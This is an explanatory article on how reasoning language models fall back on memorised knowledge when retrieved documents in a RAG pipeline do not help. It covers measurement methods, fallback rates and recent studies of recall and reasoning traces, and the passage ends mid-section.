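# How reasoning language models use internal knowledge when retrieved documents do not help

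## Retrieval, internal knowledge and reasoning training

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for text related to the user's question, then adds that text to a language model's input before the model answers. This gives the model access to facts that are newer than its training or private to one company.

When the retrieved documents lack the answer, a model can still draw on what it learned in training, called parametric knowledge or memory. It can also pick up an error from the documents, or admit that it cannot answer. Many current models are trained to write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. These reasoning models may answer from memory more often than other models when retrieval fails, but the direct evidence on this hypothesis is limited and mixed.

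### The steps of a RAG pipeline

Suppose a shopper asks: "How many days do I have to withdraw from an online purchase in the European Union?" The general rule is 14 days. A RAG system handles the question in roughly the order that Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, set out:

1. Before any question arrives, an embedding model turns each document, or each passage of a longer document, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system stores these lists in an index.
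2. When the question arrives, the system turns it into a list of numbers too.
3. A retriever scores the stored passages against the question and returns the *k* best, known as the top-*k*. Some retrievers compare the lists of numbers. Others, such as the widely used formula BM25, count shared words and give rare words more weight.
4. The system joins the question and the passages into one input, usually with an instruction from whoever runs the service.
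5. The language model generates the answer.

Commercial systems add stages to retrieval. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting and best practices for Azure OpenAI On Your Data (classic)* describes a product the company is now retiring. The software rewrites the question as several searches, then discards low-scoring passages and reranks the rest. By default, it gives the model five passages of up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) each.

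Retrieval can fail because the collection does not contain the answer or because the retriever misses it. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) measured how often the retriever missed, using a test they built from the wiki of the video game Minecraft. For 700 questions whose answers were in the collection, the retriever put the right passage in its top five 91.0% of the time, so the model lacked that passage for about one question in eleven. Retrieval fails more often on questions that require several linked facts. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) judged the supplied text insufficient for 55.4% of the cases they drew from Musique, a benchmark of such questions.

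Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, write the final step as

$$\hat{y} \sim p_\theta(Y \mid I, q, S_q)$$

where *q* is the question, *S<sub>q</sub>* the set of retrieved passages, *I* the instruction and *θ* the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer *Y*, and the system draws the actual answer *ŷ* from that distribution. Unhelpful retrieval is the case in which *S<sub>q</sub>* does not contain what the question needs. A correct answer then depends on *θ*, apart from lucky guesses, and *I* affects whether the model offers one.

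Sunil and colleagues also give a formula in which each passage contributes to the answer in proportion to its retrieval score. A pipeline that simply joins the passages has no such weighting, so the model itself has to detect when a passage is useless.

### Parametric knowledge

Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, defines parametric knowledge as the knowledge that a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights. The contrast between this knowledge and searchable text goes back to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which named RAG and joined a pretrained text generator to a store of documents. Developers could update the store by swapping its contents, but changing the knowledge in the weights takes further training or direct editing. Augenstein notes that such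 edits can disturb other knowledge.

Language models recall some facts more reliably than others. A model is more likely to recall the EU withdrawal period, which thousands of web pages repeat, than the opening hours of one shop. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) compared models' recall of facts with the popularity of the subjects and found that retrieval helped smaller models most clearly.

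Researchers also cannot simply inspect a model's weights to see whether it has stored a fact. Augenstein's group removed most of the neurons in the layers that earlier work had treated as the main store of knowledge, and the models' predictions barely changed. Researchers therefore mostly infer what a model knows from its behaviour, for instance by asking the same question without documents.

### Instruction tuning, reasoning training and the thinking switch

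A language model acquires most of its parametric knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably follow requests. In instruction tuning, developers then train the model on example requests with good replies, and often on people's preferences between replies. This stage shapes how the model follows instructions, what tone it takes and when it declines.

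Reasoning training works on a different signal. Developers typically give the model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming tasks, and let it write at length before it commits to a solution. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever kinds of intermediate text tended to precede correct solutions. The developers need not show the model what good intermediate text looks like. The text it learns to write is its reasoning trace, and the final answer depends on the trace as well as on the original input:

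$$p_\theta(y \mid I, q, S_q) = \sum_t p_\theta(t \mid I, q, S_q)\; p_\theta(y \mid I, q, S_q, t)$$

where *t* ranges over the traces the model might write.

Reasoning training may increase the use of memory for two reasons. Many of the training problems come without documents, so the model succeeds by working from the prompt and its own weights. A reward for correct answers also gives no credit for an honest "I don't know" unless the developers add it. But a long trace also gives the model room to check the passages against the question and find that the answer is not there, which could lead it to abstain. Experiments are needed to show which effect is stronger, and the result may differ between developers, some of whom also train their models on search tasks.

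Instruction tuning alone can greatly reduce a model's use of memory. Yeh and Li took questions from the trivia set TriviaQA that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, could answer unaided, and added one random document to each. The base version answered 89.4% correctly. The instruction-tuned version answered 1.7% correctly and abstained on 97.6%. Gemma was an extreme case. In the same test, Llama 4 scored 38.8% and Qwen3-Next 33.9%. The paper's appendix does not include the prompt used for answering, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from the prompt's wording. Even so, the gap between the two Gemma versions is so large that if a reasoning model from one company uses memory more than an ordinary model from another, instruction tuning could account for the whole difference.

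A fair test compares two conditions that differ only in reasoning training or only in whether the model writes a trace. Some developers release models with a thinking switch, which turns the trace on or off without changing the weights. Thakur and colleagues ran 13 such models both ways, which isolates the effect of writing the trace. Measuring the effect of reasoning training requires two versions of a model, one with that training stage and one without it, because a model with thinking turned off still has the weights that the training produced.

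### Four kinds of retrieved text

Joren and colleagues define **sufficient text** as text from which some plausible answer to the question follows. By their strict standard, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. For the shopper's question, a consumer guide that gives the 14-day period would be sufficient.

**Irrelevant text** is unrelated to the question. Experimenters usually introduce it deliberately. Yeh and Li, for example, used documents that their retriever had returned for a different question. A working search engine should rarely return irrelevant text if its collection covers the topic.

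**Hard negatives** are passages that closely resemble the question but do not answer it. In the shopper's case, this could be a retailer's page that allows 30 days to exchange goods bought in a shop. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth and a passage that gives his son Robert's. Better search does not remove the problem. Amiraz and colleagues found that the useless passages ranked near the top were the most distracting, and that a reranker made the top few even more distracting.

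Results for irrelevant text do not carry over to hard negatives. With random documents, the instruction-tuned Gemma in Yeh and Li's experiment wrongly answered only 0.7% of the questions it could answer unaided. With documents they classed as distracting, it wrongly answered 29.7%. The distracting class also includes some text that contradicts the right answer, so 29.7% overstates the effect of hard negatives alone by an unknown amount. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning models, treats random documents and hard negatives as separate conditions.

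**False or conflicting text** gives an answer that contradicts the model's memory, for example a web page that gives the withdrawal period as 21 days. Augenstein calls this a context-memory conflict. Such a page is sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition because a plausible answer follows from it. The answer "21 days" would then be grounded, meaning that the supplied documents support it, but false.

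Much research on memory and documents studies conflicts between the two, and those results may not apply to unhelpful retrieval. In a conflict, memory and the documents give different answers, and the model has to choose between them. After unhelpful retrieval, the documents contain no real candidate answer, and the model has to decide whether its memory is good enough to use. A model could follow every false document it meets and still answer from memory when the documents contain no answer. Conflicts are also less common in practice than the number of experiments suggests. Augenstein reports that synthetic datasets exaggerate their importance and that they are rare in text returned by real searches.

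### What a model can do when retrieval does not help

Suppose the system has retrieved only the page about exchanges in shops. The shopper could receive any of these replies.

| Outcome | Reply | Origin of the content |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer from memory | "You have 14 days." | The weights |
| Wrong answer from memory | "You have seven working days." | The weights, which hold an older rule |
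| Answer from the unhelpful text | "You have 30 days." | The page about exchanges in shops |
| Abstention | "These documents cover exchanges in shops. They don't give the period for online purchases." | An accurate reading of the page |
| Premise denial | "EU law gives no right to withdraw from an online purchase." | Nothing in the documents or in reliable memory |

Memory fallback covers both of the replies that come from the model's weights, right or wrong. We know the source of each reply here only because it is given in the example. In practice, "30 days" could be a faulty recollection that happens to match the page, so measuring fallback takes some care.

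Premise denial is a confident claim, though it is easy to mistake for caution because the model declines to give the requested fact. Thakur and colleagues asked models how many armor points copper horse armor provides in Minecraft. The answer is four, but the game's wiki documented the item only after they had frozen their collection. Gemma 4 31B abstained, noting that the supplied text listed only other materials. Qwen3 32B, with thinking on, replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would provide zero points, then gave the figure for golden armor. An item's absence from an old collection does not prove that it does not exist today. A player who has just seen the armor in the game will notice the error, but software that uses the answer may not detect it.

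That Qwen3 reply also shows that one response can combine several outcomes. A model may report that the documents lack the answer and then supply one from memory. How such a reply is labeled depends on the study's scoring rules. Thakur and colleagues, for example, count a denial followed by a guess as a premise denial.

### What the operator allows

The best outcome in the table depends on where the assistant is used. A general assistant helps the shopper by answering "14 days" and withholds useful information if it abstains. A retailer, however, may want its assistant to answer only from the company's own policies. The retailer may offer a longer period than the law requires, in which case answering "14 days" from memory would misinform the customer while sounding authoritative. The retailer's assistant should therefore abstain or send the customer to someone who can check.

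Operators make this choice through settings and instructions. In Azure OpenAI On Your Data, the option "Limit responses to your data" is on by default. When it is off, according to Microsoft, the model adds its own knowledge to what the documents provide. *Add knowledge to an agent*, a Microsoft lesson on Copilot Studio, advises operators to disable general knowledge if an agent should answer only from supplied information. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends explicitly telling the model to use only the supplied documents and allowing it to say "I don't know". These measures don't guarantee that the model will comply, and Microsoft acknowledges in its troubleshooting guide that its documents-only setting "isn't a hard switch".

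Instructions still have a strong effect, at least in the related case where a document contradicts what the model knows. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models the same 100 questions with the same false statements and changed only the instruction. All five followed the false statement essentially every time when told to use only the document. When they were told to use their own knowledge, the rate ranged from 6% (GPT-5.5) to 71% (DeepSeek V3).

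Researchers also set such rules, which determine what counts as a failure. Amiraz and colleagues told models to answer from a passage or else output "NO-RESPONSE", and defined the passage's distracting effect as one minus the probability of that output. On this measure, a correct "14 days" from memory raises the score just as "30 days" does. Amiraz and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question, where any reliance on memory should affect all the scores alike. Thakur and colleagues let models use both documents and memory, so a correct answer counts regardless of its source. When they tried a documents-only prompt from another benchmark on their own questions, the models declined to answer many questions that had answers.

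## How to tell whether an answer came from memory

A reply rarely shows where its content came from, so researchers ask each question twice, first with no documents (a closed-book test) and then with an unhelpful one. If the model tells the shopper "14 days" both times, and nothing in the document points to 14 days, the answer probably came from memory.

The closed-book run and the run with documents belong in separate conversations, because answering the closed-book question first could make the model rely more on memory. When Jeripity Venkata gave GPT-5.5 documents with false answers, the model adopted those answers 98.4% of the time if it had not already answered the question. The rate fell to 84.0% when the model had answered earlier in the conversation and was told that a new source disagreed.

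### The fallback rate

Let *K* be the set of questions that a model answers correctly without documents, and *M* the questions in *K* that it still answers from memory when it receives an unhelpful document. Then

$$\text{fallback rate} = \frac{|M|}{|K|}$$

Suppose researchers put 1,000 questions to two models, first alone and then with irrelevant passages. The numbers here are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
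|---|---|---|
| Correct without documents | 400 | 600 |
| Of those, still answered from memory with irrelevant passages | 200 | 300 |
| Raw rate (share of all 1,000 questions) | 20% | 30% |
| Fallback rate (share of known questions) | 50% | 50% |

Both models use half of what they know. Model B's raw rate is higher because it knows more, not because it relies on memory more. This matters when testing reasoning models, which are often newer and larger than the models researchers compare them with, and so may know more for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Small gaps also need caution because, with this many questions, chance alone could separate two such models by about six percentage points.

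*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) also counts only the questions that the model could answer alone. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed correct on 83.64% of these questions in a dataset with irrelevant text, and on 20.75% in Musique, where only part of the text was irrelevant. The datasets differ in several ways, so the gap has no single explanation, but it shows that a model's fallback rate on one test may not carry over to another.

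The rate leaves out wrong answers that came from memory. If the model tells the shopper "seven working days" in both runs, that answer probably also came from its weights. Researchers can count such repeated errors separately.

### Which questions the model knows

The denominator depends on how researchers decide that a model knows something. Multiple-choice tests credit lucky guesses. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest with chance *c* of success, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. Solving for *k* gives the correction that *CLADE* (2026) applies:

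$$k = \frac{\text{acc} - c}{1 - c}$$

In that study, a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, chose the right disease for a drug from five options 25.1% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so after correcting for guesses, only about 6.4% of the model's answers came from memory. Without this correction, roughly three quarters of the answers attributed to memory would be guesses.

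A test can also miss knowledge that the model has. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) classed 1,131 of 1,386 test items as unknown to the model, but describes this closed-book result as "a recall proxy, not proof of absent knowledge". The wording of the prompt can also affect the result. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) removed the documents but kept an instruction not to use outside knowledge, which measures only how often the model breaks that instruction. Testing recall required a second prompt that asked the model to use its own knowledge. Even a prompt like that may not show everything the model knows. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that they do not recall knowledge as well as they can by default.

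In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) counted a belief as the model's own only if the model gave it under every rewording of the question and rejected the contrary answer. They call the result a conservative lower bound. This test is stricter than a single closed-book try and selects the firmest memories, so it will probably yield a higher fallback rate.

Turning thinking on also changes what a model can recall, which makes it harder to compare fallback rates between the two settings. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on closed-book questions, and all three recalled more with thinking on. Suppose a model knows 400 answers with thinking off, and the same 400 plus 100 harder ones with it on. Given irrelevant passages, it answers 200 of the shared 400 from memory in either setting, and 20 of the extra 100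 with thinking on. Its fallback rate is then 50% with thinking off (200 of 400) and 44% with thinking on (220 of 500), even though thinking produced 20 more answers from memory. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the settings on the 400 shared questions and reporting the extra 100 separately.

### Instructions and wording

When the prompt allows the model to answer from memory, the test measures whether the model recalls the fact and uses it. When the prompt forbids using memory, the same test measures how often the model disobeys, and when the prompt doesn't mention memory, it measures what the model does by default. Results from these three conditions should not be ranked together.

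Small changes in a question's wording can also affect whether a model answers from memory. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Just replacing the plain question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course" changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the remembered answer by 95 percentage points. These statements contradicted what the models remembered, and passages that are merely unhelpful may produce smaller changes. Comparisons between models still need identical wording for every model, and preferably several versions of it.

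### Matched and unmatched models

Larger models in the same experiment tended to favor the remembered answer, partly because they had one. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not name a single book's author even without a false statement in the prompt, so their tendency to follow the text is little evidence of how they weigh text against memory. Comparing a large reasoning model with a small ordinary one would mix any effect of reasoning with these differences in size and knowledge.

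The choice of baseline matters even within one model family. Mistral released its Ministral-3 models in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the reasoning versions used the remembered answer 5.0 percentage points less than the base versions, while the instruction-tuned versions used it 20.9 points more. The reasoning versions therefore used it about 26 points less than the instruction-tuned versions. The main scoring method also used only the first ten tokens of each reply, too few for a full reasoning trace, so these figures are weak evidence of how the models behave when they reason at length.

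### Choosing and checking the passages

Plausible text misleads models more than absurd text does, just as hard negatives mislead them more than random passages do (see the previous section). When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

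Random text can still interfere with recall. *DisentQA* (2022), an early study of models trained to state their remembered answer separately, found slightly worse recall with a random passage than with an empty one. To separate the effect of useless content from the effect of any extra text, researchers therefore also need an empty or neutral condition.

Researchers must also check that the passage really lacks the answer. Joren and colleagues tested several methods for this on 115 cases that people had labeled. Searching the text for the known answer gave the right label 80.9% of the time. A text search can miss a paraphrased answer, or find the right words in a passage that does not answer the question. A model trained to judge entailment (whether one statement follows from another) reached 82.6%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 93.0%.

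An insufficient passage can help a model answer correctly even when the model doesn't fully remember the answer. The older models that Joren and colleagues tested answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. The models probably remembered most of these answers, but the researchers also found lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions and passages that supplied one missing link in a chain of facts. In *IRB* (2026), Do, Taleka and colleagues likewise found that models answered 40–54% of ordinary questions correctly when both closed-book recall and retrieval had failed. Questions about events after a model's training are a useful control because the model should not have their answers in memory.

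### Scoring answers and refusals

The simplest way to score a reply is to check whether it contains the expected answer. This works for short facts, but it doesn't show where the answer came from and may miss an alternative spelling.

A second method splits the reply into sentences and tests whether the documents entail each one. This catches unsupported claims in long replies, but an unsupported sentence may come from memory, or be a guess or an invention. The method also makes short replies seem less reliant on memory. If two models answer "14 days" from memory and one adds three true sentences of background, also from memory, that model will appear to use memory far more.

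Many studies use another language model to grade the replies, and that model's own knowledge can bias the grades. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with human grades on 50 examples. Agreement was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the human graders and 0.90 among the humans, on a scale that corrects for chance and where 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a passage recommended motor oil for toothache. The tested model repeated the advice, as the task required, but GPT-4o marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous.

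Whether researchers count abstentions can change how models rank. Models A and B had the same fallback rate because each answered half of its known questions from memory. Suppose A abstained on 150 of its other 200 known questions and answered 50 wrongly, while B abstained on 30 of its other 300 and answered 270 wrongly. If researchers exclude abstentions, A's fallback rate rises to 80% (200 of 250) and B's to about 53% (300 of 570).

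In Jeripity Venkata's multi-turn test, DeepSeek V3 gave neither the remembered answer nor the document's answer 25.5% of the time, compared with at most 5.9% for the other models. How such replies are counted can change a result. One analysis found that Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted false documents more on well-known subjects, but the effect was statistically significant only when the analysis excluded these replies, not when it treated them as a separate outcome. Publishing the count for every outcome lets readers recalculate the rate under either rule.

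### MemoReason: making memory useless

Another way to detect answers that came from memory is to change the facts so that memory no longer helps. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and prepared 12 questions for each. They made ten fictitious versions of every article, replacing people, places, companies, numbers and dates with invented ones of the same kind. Rules kept each version coherent, so that parts still added up to totals and events stayed in order. An AI system drafted the material and fifteen people checked it. Nearly half of the question-answer pairs needed changes.

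For example, one fictitious article dates the liberation of "Velanthor" to 1938 and the founding of its council to 1949. A model that reads the dates and subtracts will get 11 years without any prior knowledge of the place. Because the text's structure and the task's steps stay the same, lower accuracy on the fictitious version indicates that familiarity with the original content was helping.

All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions when the replacements changed the correct answer. Across questions that required arithmetic, reasoning about time or other inference, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, and every drop was statistically significant. The largest drop on a single type of question was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on inference.

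Invented names may explain part of the overall effect because they are harder to follow. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost accuracy mainly when the names changed. But awkward names probably don't explain the whole effect, since Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 4.45 points on questions whose answers stayed the same when the researchers changed only numbers and dates and kept the real names.

If the models had skipped the document and recalled the answer, they should have given the original, real-world answer to the fictitious question. That answer accounted for only 1.0% to 3.2% of failures on reasoning questions, and at most 1.0% on questions that required simple extraction. To test whether the invented names had prevented recall, Tighidet and colleagues restored the real names for four models while keeping the numbers and dates changed. The rates stayed between 1.95% and 3.22%. Direct copying from memory therefore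 caused few of the models' errors. Familiarity did help them work with the text, but the experiment does not identify how.

*MemoReason* also compared OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model of the same size. The reasoning model was 15.00 points more accurate on the real versions and 12.62 points more accurate on the fictitious ones, so it gained slightly more where memory could help. Yet it gave the remembered answer in 1.0% of its failures, compared with 2.5% for the Instruct model. The two models may differ in other parts of their training, so the comparison is only partly matched.

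These results do not measure how often models answer from memory when a document is irrelevant. In most of the test the document contained the answer, and the prompt instructed models to use only the document. A model could follow that prompt and still answer from memory when a document is useless and the instructions allow it.

The closest cases are the questions that the documents could not answer, where the correct response was "Cannot be determined". If models often filled such gaps from memory, they should have declined correctly more often on the fictitious versions, where memory could not help. On reasoning questions of this kind, the change ranged from 5.5 points worse to 4.2 points better, with no consistent direction. So there was little sign that models fell back on memory under a strict prompt. However, the researchers did not first check whether the models knew the missing facts.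 A test of fallback would need that check and a prompt that permits memory.

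## How reasoning leads from an unhelpful document to a remembered answer

Suppose again that the system has retrieved only the page about exchanges in shops, and that a reasoning model still tells the shopper "14 days". Its trace might go through these steps:

1. The model restates what the page covers: exchanges, 30 days, goods bought in a shop.
2. It notes that the page gives no period for online purchases.
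3. It searches its memory of EU consumer law, perhaps writing down that a 2011 directive replaced an older rule of seven working days.
4. It checks a candidate answer, 14 days, against what it has written.
5. It commits to that answer. It could also abstain at this point.

The evidence for these steps comes from separate experiments, and those on recall gave the models no documents.

### Noticing that the passage does not help

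While developing a method for reranking passages, Chen, Huang and colleagues (*LIR3AG*, 2025) examined what a reasoning model writes when given retrieved text. They ran Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family, on 500 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. They proposed two patterns after an initial look at the reasoning traces, then used GPT-4o-mini to label every trace. In 58.8% of them, Qwen3 worked directly from the retrieved text. In 39.0%, it compared the text with its own knowledge to settle a conflict or fill a gap. The remaining 2.2% were ambiguous.

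Qwen3 usually drew on its own knowledge when the passages were irrelevant. Its trace typically included a phrase such as "doesn't mention", followed by facts from memory, often at some length. This matches steps 2 and 3 of the shopper's example, so at least one reasoning model sometimes reasons this way.

We can't tell whether reasoning makes this route more common, because the study has no non-reasoning control, covers one model family and relies on one automatic annotator. The 39.0% is not a fallback rate, because it counts both conflicts and gaps, and a trace that draws on memory can still end in a wrong answer or an abstention.

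Chen and colleagues also scored Qwen3 with thinking on and off. On HotpotQA, thinking raised Qwen3-32B's share of exactly correct answers from 17.6% to 25.4% without documents, and from 34.6% to 38.0% with them. On Musique, the gain was larger with documents (18.2% to 27.1%) than without (3.2% to 8.6%). Thinking seems to help the model both recall facts and use the text it is given. But these averages combine questions where retrieval succeeded with questions where it failed, so they don't show which source the model used when the documents didn't help.

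Irrelevant text can also make a trace shorter. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labeled as old data, in front of mathematics and science problems. All five models they tested wrote shorter traces. On 400 olympiad problems, the average trace from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 24,180 tokens to 11,876, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's traces shrank by only 14%, and its accuracy fell by 2.5 points. The paper's largest reduction in trace length, 74%, came from a different condition, in which an unrelated problem appeared earlier in the conversation.

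Most of the lost text came from the end of the trace. On an easier set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B first stated a candidate answer after 797 tokens without the plays and 698 with them, a 12% drop. The part of the trace after that point shrank by 36%. To test whether the plays themselves made the model check its work less, Rodionov and colleagues deleted the last 64 tokens of nearly finished traces and let the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text in the prompt, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. With the Shakespeare, it also wrote "Wait" and "But" about half as often and reported higher confidence in the same partial solutions.

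These results conflict less with the LIR3AG traces than they seem to, because the tasks differ. A mathematics problem contains everything the model needs, so the model doesn't need information from the plays. Qwen3-32B's traces mention them only in passing, for instance in a line about whether the problem came from *Coriolanus*. In a RAG system, the passage is supposed to hold the answer and is usually on the right topic, so the model has to work out whether the answer is there, which takes extra text. For example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer responses to distracting passages in an experiment covered in the next section.

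The amount of text also differs, as the Azure product described earlier supplies about 5,000 tokens by default, far less than 64,000. Still, a few hundred irrelevant tokens were enough to shorten the traces of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, by 18%. Both effects could therefore occur in a single trace, although neither study tested this. The model would do more work at the start to assess the passage and fewer checks at the end. If so, a remembered answer would get less scrutiny after unhelpful retrieval than with no documents.

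### How far a trace can be trusted

Researchers who label traces assume that the traces show where answers come from. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* by editing the traces of six open models. They used multiple-choice questions, 198 of them difficult science questions and 88 about general facts.

In one experiment, researchers inserted a false step into the model's reasoning, such as a restatement of the options with the letters shifted, and let the model continue. They counted the result as faithful if the model corrected the error and kept its conclusion, or followed the error and changed its conclusion to match. On the factual questions, the six models' average rates of faithful results ranged from 49% to 68%. In the other cases, what the model wrote about the step did not match the step's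 effect on the conclusion.

In another experiment, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of the trace and checked whether the final reply agreed with it. On factual questions, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate R1's output) followed the altered conclusion 81.8% of the time. Skywork-OR1, which is that same distilled model further trained with reinforcement learning, followed it 49.6% of the time, and QwQ-32B, also trained with reinforcement learning, followed it 13.4% of the time. It is sensible for a model to ignore a conclusion that contradicts the rest of the trace for no reason. But the low rates mean that the conclusion in a trace can be a poor guide to what determined the reply.

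In one of the printed cases, QwQ drew on memory after the reasoning trace had ended. The question was about a percentage of people from Tunisia, and the trace ended with option B, 39%, as the answer. QwQ chose B when it had to answer immediately, but when it could write an explanation first, it cited a 2018 Pew Research Center survey and chose A, 24%. It had no document to consult, so what it wrote about the survey came from its weights, whether recalled or invented.

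A trace containing "the document doesn't mention this, but I recall..." is therefore useful evidence of memory fallback, but not proof. The model may also use memory without mentioning it in the trace. HotpotQA's questions come from Wikipedia, which most language models have seen in training, so some of the 58.8% of traces that cite only the retrieved text may lead to answers that Qwen3 would have given without that text. The closed-book comparisons in the previous section avoid this problem by changing what the model receives and checking its answer.

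### Searching memory

The evidence that writing a trace helps a model recall facts is much stronger. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues turned thinking on and off in the same model, so both settings drew on the same stored knowledge. They asked 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, which fills simple templates with different names. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question in each setting.

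Their main measure was pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model gives *c* correct answers in *n* samples, the standard estimate for that question is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and the score for a dataset is the average over its questions. For example, a model that answers correctly in 5 of 100 samples has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@10 of about 42%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At high *k*, the measure shows whether the model can reach the answer at all.

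Thinking raised pass@*k* for all three models on both datasets, and the gap often widened as *k* grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled the score at some values of *k*. Thinking produced correct answers that the model almost never gave in 100 attempts without it. If thinking had only made likely answers more likely, repeated sampling without it would have found the same answers, and the scores should have converged at high *k*.

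The gain from thinking does not seem to come from breaking hard questions into parts. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions require only one fact, and thinking helped no more on the complex questions than on the simple ones, though there were too few complex questions for a precise comparison. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also attributes the benefit mainly to recall. With thinking on, models answered the same question correctly in a larger share of attempts, which is hard to explain by a wider spread of guesses. The paper estimates that frontier models can recall 10–20% of facts only when they think.

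**Extra computation.** A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so a longer reasoning trace allows more computation before the answer. To test whether the extra computation alone helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% with this filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

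A single copy of the sentence helped less than the long filler, so the gain did not come only from switching to thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved as the filler grew to about 2,000 tokens, then declined. No amount of filler matched real traces.

One question was when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. The model answered 2019 with thinking off and 2018, the correct year, with thinking on, although in its trace it only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but not with the single sentence.

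**Related facts.** The words in a trace matter too. Gekhman and colleagues had a language model list the facts in each trace, leaving out restatements of the question and statements that gave away the answer. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the list as context with thinking turned off, and it did considerably better than with meaningless text of similar length. It did better still when they left thinking on and replaced the trace with the list, matching its full-trace performance on EntityQuestions. The researchers call this effect factual priming, meaning that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall.

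Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. The researchers then deleted the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list, and it answered correctly even with thinking off. When given filler text instead, it named the seventh king. This filtering removed only statements that tied the answer to the question, so a list could still mention the right name in another context, and part of the measured gain may come from such mentions.

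Factual priming may also matter in RAG. A passage about Nepal's earlier kings would not answer this question, but it could help a model remember the tenth. If so, models may answer from memory more successfully after retrieving a related but insufficient passage than after retrieving a random one. Gekhman and colleagues did not test retrieved passages.

A model can prime itself with false statements as easily as with true ones. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts in each trace. They kept the traces whose facts Gemini could verify or refute, and compared traces with no false facts to traces with at least one.

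| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct answers when all facts in the trace were true | Correct answers when at least one was false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions probably explain part of this difference, since they lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers. When the researchers compared traces for the same question, those with false facts still led to fewer correct answers, but the gap was smaller. Even that comparison is observational, so a trace may contain a false fact because the model was already heading for a wrong answer.

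In a simulation, keeping only traces with correct facts raised accuracy modestly, from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. In a RAG system, a detailed trace does not guarantee a sound answer from memory. The supporting facts come from the same weights as the answer, and an unhelpful passage cannot correct them if they are wrong.

### What reinforcement learning adds to recall

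Switching thinking on and off does not isolate the effect of reasoning training. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) studied that training in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*. They first tested eight pairs of public models, without documents, on obscure facts, patent codes and medical codes. Each pair had an instruction-tuned version and a reasoning version.

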